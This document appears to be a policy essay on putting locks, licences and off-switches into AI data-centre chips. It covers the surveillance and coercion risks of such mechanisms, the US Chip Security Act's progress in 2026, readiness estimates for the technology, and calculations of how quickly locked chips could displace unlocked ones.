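Petrie and colleagues reply that these mechanisms would go into data-centre chips, so they would be of limited use for controlling ordinary political activity. They add that a government could already sell powerful chips only to licensed cloud providers and order those providers to watch their customers. They accept that their design could make mass surveillance more efficient, and they want legal, perhaps constitutional, limits on the rules that governments may install.

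The comparison with cloud providers is fair for a government already determined to spy. It is less reassuring about governments that hold back because such orders take a lot of resources or would attract attention. Once every chip enforced rules automatically, a government could add a new rule with far fewer resources.

### Coercion by whoever holds the keys

Fear of foreign control has already affected chip sales. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. It published no evidence of a backdoor.

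In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's GPUs do not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He accepted optional software that customers control, such as the feature that lets people wipe a lost phone, but rejected a permanent switch that customers could not remove.

Publishing the design, as FlexHEG's designers propose, could address the suspicion of a hidden backdoor if China's inspectors could check that the chips matched it. It doesn't address the objection to an open veto, because if the United States alone signed the licences, China could still lose the use of its chips the next month, even with full access to the firmware.

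*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* offers a partial answer by separating common rules from discretionary licences. A common rule, such as a limit on training runs, applies to every chip, so the governments that set it cannot easily single out one country. A discretionary licence can target one owner, which may be necessary if that owner breaks the agreement in a way the chips cannot detect. The paper suggests that such licences could require signatures from all or most of a group of governments.

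Common rules that need unanimous consent would give China the most protection, because nobody could tighten them without its signature. But if China broke the agreement, it could also veto any new rule proposed in response. With discretionary licences and a 3-of-5 quorum, the others could respond to a violation, but they could also refuse China's licences over an unrelated trade dispute. Letting China license its own chips would remove that danger, but also any restraint on China. Any group able to punish a country for cheating can also pressure a country that hasn't cheated, so the choice of rules can reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

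### A target for attackers

Reber also argued that kill switches would help hackers and hostile governments. An attacker could steal the signing keys and license forbidden work. They might also be able to shut down data centres across the world by destroying the keys or finding a flaw in the circuit that stops the chip.

Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. The chip gave the government a way to read encrypted messages, and two agencies each held part of the key for each chip. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users keep the encryption without giving the government access. The case supports Reber's point that such mechanisms can contain unexpected flaws, although this one helped users escape control rather than letting outsiders attack them.

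A quorum makes theft harder, but it doesn't protect against a flaw in the chip's own checking logic. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their secure processor adds complexity and has extensive access to the AI chip. They would keep the processor simple, publish its design for outsiders to test, and correct flaws through updates. They also argue that the processor's encryption and enclosure would protect the chip from attacks that work today.

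Tracking software can have flaws too, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* objects to mandatory tracking for this reason. But a tracker that can't stop the chip gives an attacker less to exploit. A stolen list of chip locations would be embarrassing and perhaps dangerous, but a stolen or broken off-switch could halt a hospital's model.

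### US law in December 2026

In early December 2026, the United States was close to requiring some form of tracking, but not a lock. In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, described a plan that included both. Exported chips would show that they were in a location their export licences allowed, and chips without a valid licence would not start.

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) on 15 May 2025, with Foster among its sponsors. The bill did not require unlicensed chips to stay off, but according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, it would have directed the Commerce Department to assess further mechanisms, including ones that slow a chip down or switch it off.

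FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. In June, Huizenga filed a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Within a year of the Act becoming law, Commerce would have to require a way to check whether exported AI chips had reached forbidden destinations. This could be a timed signal to a landmark server, but the Act would not necessarily put a tracker in every chip, because Commerce could also accept periodic inspections or statements from a trusted company that had continuous control of the chips.

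The June text also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Act, describes a clause in the March version as ensuring that required mechanisms do not affect how chips function. The June wording is weaker than that description because it does not forbid Commerce from requiring a kill switch. It also leaves the department's other export-control powers unchanged.

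The Commerce Department would have to study improved mechanisms within two years, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and could require them up to two years later. A future government might try to use this power to introduce operating licences, though the clause about kill switches would make that harder to justify.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that administering the March version would take the equivalent of ten full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031. It excludes manufacturers' spending on the mechanisms because it treats the mechanisms as conditions of an export licence. Rehman, who has no legal background, reasonably objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the March version calls inspections "periodic" but does not require them to be random or unannounced. A company could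 therefore bring diverted chips back, or move suspicious equipment out, before the inspectors arrived.

By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). In early December, after a scandal at Nvidia had renewed scrutiny of chip exports, congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The sources said that the Act had changed little. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has done so every year for half a century, so the Act was likely to become law.

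### Lost sales, and where the Act would apply

The chip industry publicly objected that tracking might not work and that customers would stop trusting American chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026), whose members include Nvidia, called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) attributes the account to an interview with MIT Technology Review. Nobody put the assurance in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

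According to Eastland, Nvidia announced around the end of November that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. This requirement makes it hard for Nvidia to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate.

The worry about trust is harder to dismiss, especially for a lock that could disable chips. A foreign company might accept an inspection once a year but refuse to buy chips that Washington could switch off. How many sales manufacturers would lose depends on whether buyers can get good enough chips elsewhere. The US House of Representatives amendment would have Commerce compare foreign chips with American ones every year. Commerce could waive the requirements only if it found that they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness, that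 they harmed national security, and that its other powers could not deal with the supply of foreign chips. These conditions are demanding, so manufacturers could lose a good deal of business before they qualified for a waiver.

The amendment also does not direct Commerce to apply any of these requirements to chips inside the United States. Even if Commerce later added an off-switch under the Act, it would target exported chips, and a company training a model in Texas could continue.

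## How ready the technology is and how long deployment would take

Before a government could put a lock on every AI chip, someone would have to build one. Published estimates of how long this would take range from less than a year to about eight years. The estimates differ mostly because they cover different mechanisms and assume different attackers.

### What the estimates cover

Al Ramiah and colleagues, who use "model locking" narrowly to mean encrypting weights, describe it as difficult to implement. They take their figure of one to five years from page 51 of Scher and Thiergart, which is about data-centre security rather than chips that encrypt weights.

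The next page of their report gives an estimate of two to six years for restrictions on nearly all the world's AI chips, such as letting them run only approved models. These restrictions are closer to model locking.

Scher and Thiergart assume in all their figures that governments want the mechanism as urgently as the United States wanted to respond to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also assume that governments could easily arrange for the thousands of people that many mechanisms would take to implement. They call these assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the figures. A "medium" rating means that the mechanism needs some new technology, which fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year.

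*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades how ready each mechanism is now. "High" means no technological obstacle remains, and "low" means no working prototype exists. It gives a low grade to controls built into chips and to models that run only on particular hardware, for which it cites Clifford and colleagues' locks.

Ansari sorts mechanisms into four levels of readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or are already in use, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Ansari assigned the levels using published work, without a panel of experts, and notes that secret projects may be further ahead.

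Ansari also cites an estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers, who wrote one of the 2024 reports that proposed offline licensing. They expected leading chip companies to need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and another four years to deploy them widely enough.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful, even though it deliberately makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions. It concludes that, with serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years, partly by installing special-purpose hardware there. But a lock has to do more than verification does, because it must prevent violations and not just reveal them.

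| Assessment | What it rated | Rating | Scale or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Encrypted weights | Difficult, 1–5 years | Time taken from a page about data-centre security |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chip licences through firmware | Easy, within a year | Low resistance to tampering |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chip licences through firmware | Medium, 1–3 years | Very strong political will |
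| Scher and Thiergart | FlexHEG | Medium, 2–5 years | Very strong political will |
| Scher and Thiergart | Restrictions on nearly all AI chips | Medium, 2–6 years | Very strong political will |
| Barnett and colleagues | Controls built into chips | Low | Readiness in 2025 |
| Barnett and colleagues | Models tied to particular hardware | Low | Readiness in 2025 |
| Ansari | Off-switches in chips, and licences that hardware enforces | Requires R&D | Published evidence up to early 2026 |
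| Ansari | Disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically | Published evidence up to early 2026 |
| Ansari | Limits on connections between chips | Near-term in the data centre, speculative on the chip | Published evidence up to early 2026 |
| Aarne, Fist and Withers, cited by Ansari | Controls on the chip | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more | Leading chip companies do the work |
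| *Verification for International AI Governance* | Verifying rules on AI in data centres | Possible within a few years | Pessimistic assumptions, but a serious effort |

### Why the ratings differ

Aaron Scher helped write two of these assessments. In 2024 he and Thiergart gave FlexHEG a medium rating, and in 2025 he and his co-authors gave controls built into chips a low one. The ratings are compatible because the first is about what a determined government could build in a few years and the second is about what existed in 2025.

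Readiness depends just as much on who the attacker is assumed to be. Al Ramiah and colleagues call firmware licences easy because manufacturers could add them to existing chips with an update, but acknowledge that they would not resist tampering well. Scher and Thiergart think these licences are very unlikely to withstand a state. They want a mechanism to make cheating at least a hundred times harder. For example, a forbidden training run that would take a state 100 days on unlocked chips should take 10,000 days, or about 27 years, if the state has to defeat the lock.

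Ratings of chip location checks vary widely. Scher and Thiergart rate checks based on signal delay as highly feasible but estimate they would take two to four years. Barnett and colleagues give location tracking through chip hardware a low grade, while Ansari calls the software version near-term. The software version would probably catch a careless smuggler today, but not a state that had extracted a chip's private key.

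Some ratings also rely on old evidence. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that confidential computing did not yet work across several GPUs, citing the 2024 FlexHEG report. Two months later, Asad and Grunseid published measurements of it working across eight GPUs. Their result makes encrypted weights more practical for a large finished model, but it doesn't affect Ansari's ratings for off-switches and licences, which depend on resistance to physical attack.

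### What is missing

Manufacturers already sell many of the parts needed for a lock, but they design them for customers who don't want to break them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, a 2026 guide to the report Scher and Thiergart worked on there, explains that current chip security isn't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's private key.

| Part | What exists | What is missing | Estimate |
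|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Private keys built into chips such as the H100 | Evidence that a state with the chip in its laboratory cannot extract the key | High feasibility, 1–3 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Protected area for the weights | Confidential computing on up to eight GPUs | Protection against physical attack, and efficient use across thousands of GPUs | Medium, 1–4 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
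| Expiring licence | Secure boot, fuses and software licences for shared GPUs | A licence check on the chip that its owner cannot bypass | Medium, 1–3 years for firmware (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Tamper-proof enclosure | Certified enclosures for small coprocessors | One that copes with an AI chip's heat and fast connections | Medium, 1–5 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Secure processor that passes on receipts | Published designs and a prototype that measures power | A device that controls a chip's data and counts computation across a cluster | Medium, 2–5 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
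| Quorum approval of training runs | Ordinary digital signatures | A prototype, and rules for a signatory that doesn't respond | Speculative (Ansari) |
| Lock inside the network | Tests on small and medium-sized models | Evidence that it resists an attacker with a large budget | Low readiness (Barnett and colleagues) |

Different teams could develop these parts at the same time, so adding up the estimates would exaggerate the wait. But a lock that needs several parts isn't ready until the last one is. Suppose a design needs the first five parts in the table, and each has an 80% chance of being ready within five years. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five are ready is:

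0.8^5 ≈ 33%

The chances for each part are probably linked, since a well-funded programme would help every part. Even so, an estimate for one part is too optimistic for the whole lock.

Two rival governments would also have to trust that nobody had added a backdoor at the factory. Scher and Thiergart suggest that experts from each country examine the chip's design and test a random sample of finished chips. They think new chips with better security would take at least two years, including the time to test them and establish this trust. The experts would see trade secrets, so the manufacturer might resist even if both governments agreed.

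Nobody has measured how much a complete lock would slow a chip down. Ansari calls the effect of FlexHEG's secure processor on performance an open engineering question. Petrie and Aarne estimate a 3% slowdown, but only from encryption.

### Development in 2026

Chipmakers are developing some of the missing parts for commercial reasons. Nvidia has kept confidential computing in its newer GPUs. Samples of AMD's tamper-resistant chips are due in 2027, and these chips could show whether a layer of sensors works reliably in mass production.

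The designs meant for governing AI are less advanced. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had fabricated FlexHEG or the embedded off-switches, or tested them against physical attacks. The prototypes using off-the-shelf parts that FlexHEG's designers described in 2024 and 2025 could help with the software, but they would show little about whether a sealed AI chip can withstand physical attacks in a laboratory.

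Ansari recommends near-term investment in four technologies: on-chip counters that measure computation, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, FlexHEG, and licences enforced by hardware. Ansari also advises governments to fund this research before passing laws that depend on it, because an unenforceable law would damage the regulator's credibility.

That advice is sound for a law that requires a finished lock by a fixed date. But chipmakers have little reason to develop a lock their customers don't want, and a credible prospect of regulation might change that. The Chip Security Act would take a middle course and have the Commerce Department study stronger mechanisms before deciding whether to require them.

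Scher and Thiergart think that if a national government made these mechanisms a priority, it could have minimal versions in months and more robust ones in a few years. They worry that governments will act only after a disaster, when a few years may be too long to wait. They therefore want work to start early on projects that more money cannot speed up much, including FlexHEG and a register of existing chips.

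### How quickly locked chips would replace unlocked ones

When the first locked chips go on sale, every chip already in use will be unlocked. Suppose that from then on every new chip has the lock, no old chip retires, and the world's total AI computing power grows by a factor g each year. After t years the total is g^t times its starting level, but the unlocked part hasn't changed. Its share of the total is therefore:

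1 ÷ g^t

If computing power doubles every year, the unlocked share after four years is 1/16, or about 6%. Barnett and colleagues cite recent forecasts of faster growth. One, from 2025, is for AI computing power to grow tenfold in two years, or about 3.2 times a year. Others are for hundredfold growth by 2030, or about 2.5 times a year if it starts from 2025.

| Years after the first locked chips | Unlocked share, g = 2 | Unlocked share, g = 2.5 | Unlocked share, g = 3.2 |
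|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 32% |
| 2 | 25% | 16% | 10% |
| 3 | 13% | 6% | 3% |
| 4 | 6% | 3% | 1% |

These figures make the four years that Aarne, Fist and Withers allowed for deployment look reasonable or even cautious. At the fastest growth rate, locked chips would provide 90% of the world's AI computing power within two years.

The small percentages are misleading because the amount of unlocked computing power is the same in every row. Suppose it is equivalent to 10 million H100s. In the earlier example, 2,900 H100s completed a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The unlocked chips could complete about 3,450 such runs every 100 days, in the fourth year as well as the first.

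Some chips would fail or become too expensive to run. If 10% went out of use each year, about two-thirds would remain after four years. Owners might keep old chips longer than usual, because chips that work without authorisation would become more valuable.

A delay before the first locked chips would do more damage than a slow rollout, because every chip added in the meantime would be unlocked. If the stock of unlocked chips grew by a factor of 3.2 a year, it would grow almost sixfold during an 18-month development programme and a hundredfold during a four-year one. Growth that fast may not last four years, but even if the stock only doubled each year, it would grow sixteenfold over that period.

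The calculation also assumes that every manufacturer complies. If locks covered only 90% of new computing power, the unlocked share after four years at the fastest rate would be:

1% + (10% × 99%) ≈ 11%

Unlocked computing power would have grown elevenfold, and most of it would be in new chips. A regulator should therefore worry more about a factory making chips outside the scheme than about how slowly old chips wear out.

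A government could shorten the wait by adding locks to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a secure processor and enclosure fitted around the chip would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. Technicians would have to modify about 27,400 chips a day to reach 10 million in a year. They would also need to find and physically access the chips, and the owners with the most to hide would be the least likely to help. A firmware update would be much faster but easier to defeat.

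### The closing window

Locks on chips depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips. Ansari names TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the manufacturers of the most advanced processors in 2023. If factories that can make such chips spread to countries that reject the scheme, buyers who don't want a lock can buy from those factories.

Ansari estimates that this concentration could stop being useful by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. If development started in January 2027 and took 18 months, followed by four years of deployment, locked chips would be widespread by mid-2032. If development took four years instead, they would be widespread by the start of 2035. So even the fastest programme would finish at about the time the concentration stops being useful in the pessimistic case, and the slowest would finish only a year or so before that happens in the optimistic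 case.

The dates for the window are much less certain than the arithmetic. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese chipmaking is generations behind in important areas, and another that some Chinese chips are close to matching recent Western designs. A lock might also speed up the development of rival chips. Ansari describes a model of export controls by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls backfire because they encourage the rival to develop its own chips. Buyers who feared that Washington could switch off their chips would have a similar incentive.

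### What a finished lock would miss

Better algorithms would make the remaining unlocked chips more useful. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that took 100 days to train on 2,900 chips could be matched four years later using about 180 chips in the same time.

Developers can also improve a model without a large training run. Ansari cites a finding that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. Using more computation on each question can also improve a finished model's answers without any training.

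Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are a greater problem for weight encryption. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that they were about four months behind the best closed models. If that gap persists, even a perfect lock on a leading model would keep most of its abilities from outsiders for only about four months, until they could download a similar model. Encryption would still protect the developer's investment and any abilities that open models are slower to match.

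Locking chips could stop people from running a published model, but only on those chips. A model with a trillion weights fits on sixteen H100s, so 10 million unlocked H100s could run 625,000 copies. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably infeasible for an authority to control all the hardware that can run a model small enough for home computers. A government could instead restrict the publication of dangerous models. Barnett and colleagues give such restrictions a high grade for readiness because they need no new technology, but a government cannot use them to recall a model that people have already downloaded.

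Supporters can reply that a lock doesn't need to cover every chip to constrain the largest training runs. The computation used in leading runs has doubled about every six months, according to figures that Ansari cites. Suppose the largest run uses 100,000 H100s when the first locked chips appear. If the trend continues, a leading run of the same length four years later would need the equivalent of:

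100,000 × 2^8 = 25.6 million H100s

That is more than twice the total stock of unlocked chips in the example, which would be spread among thousands of owners. A developer who wanted to stay at the frontier would need locked chips and permission to use them.

This argument is good if the main danger comes from whichever model is most advanced, or from one country getting far ahead of the others. It is much weaker if the danger starts at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. As training needs less computing power, the unlocked chips would eventually be enough to reach that level, so the lock could only delay the danger. The delay would be useful if governments spent it preparing defences against a model they could no longer prevent.
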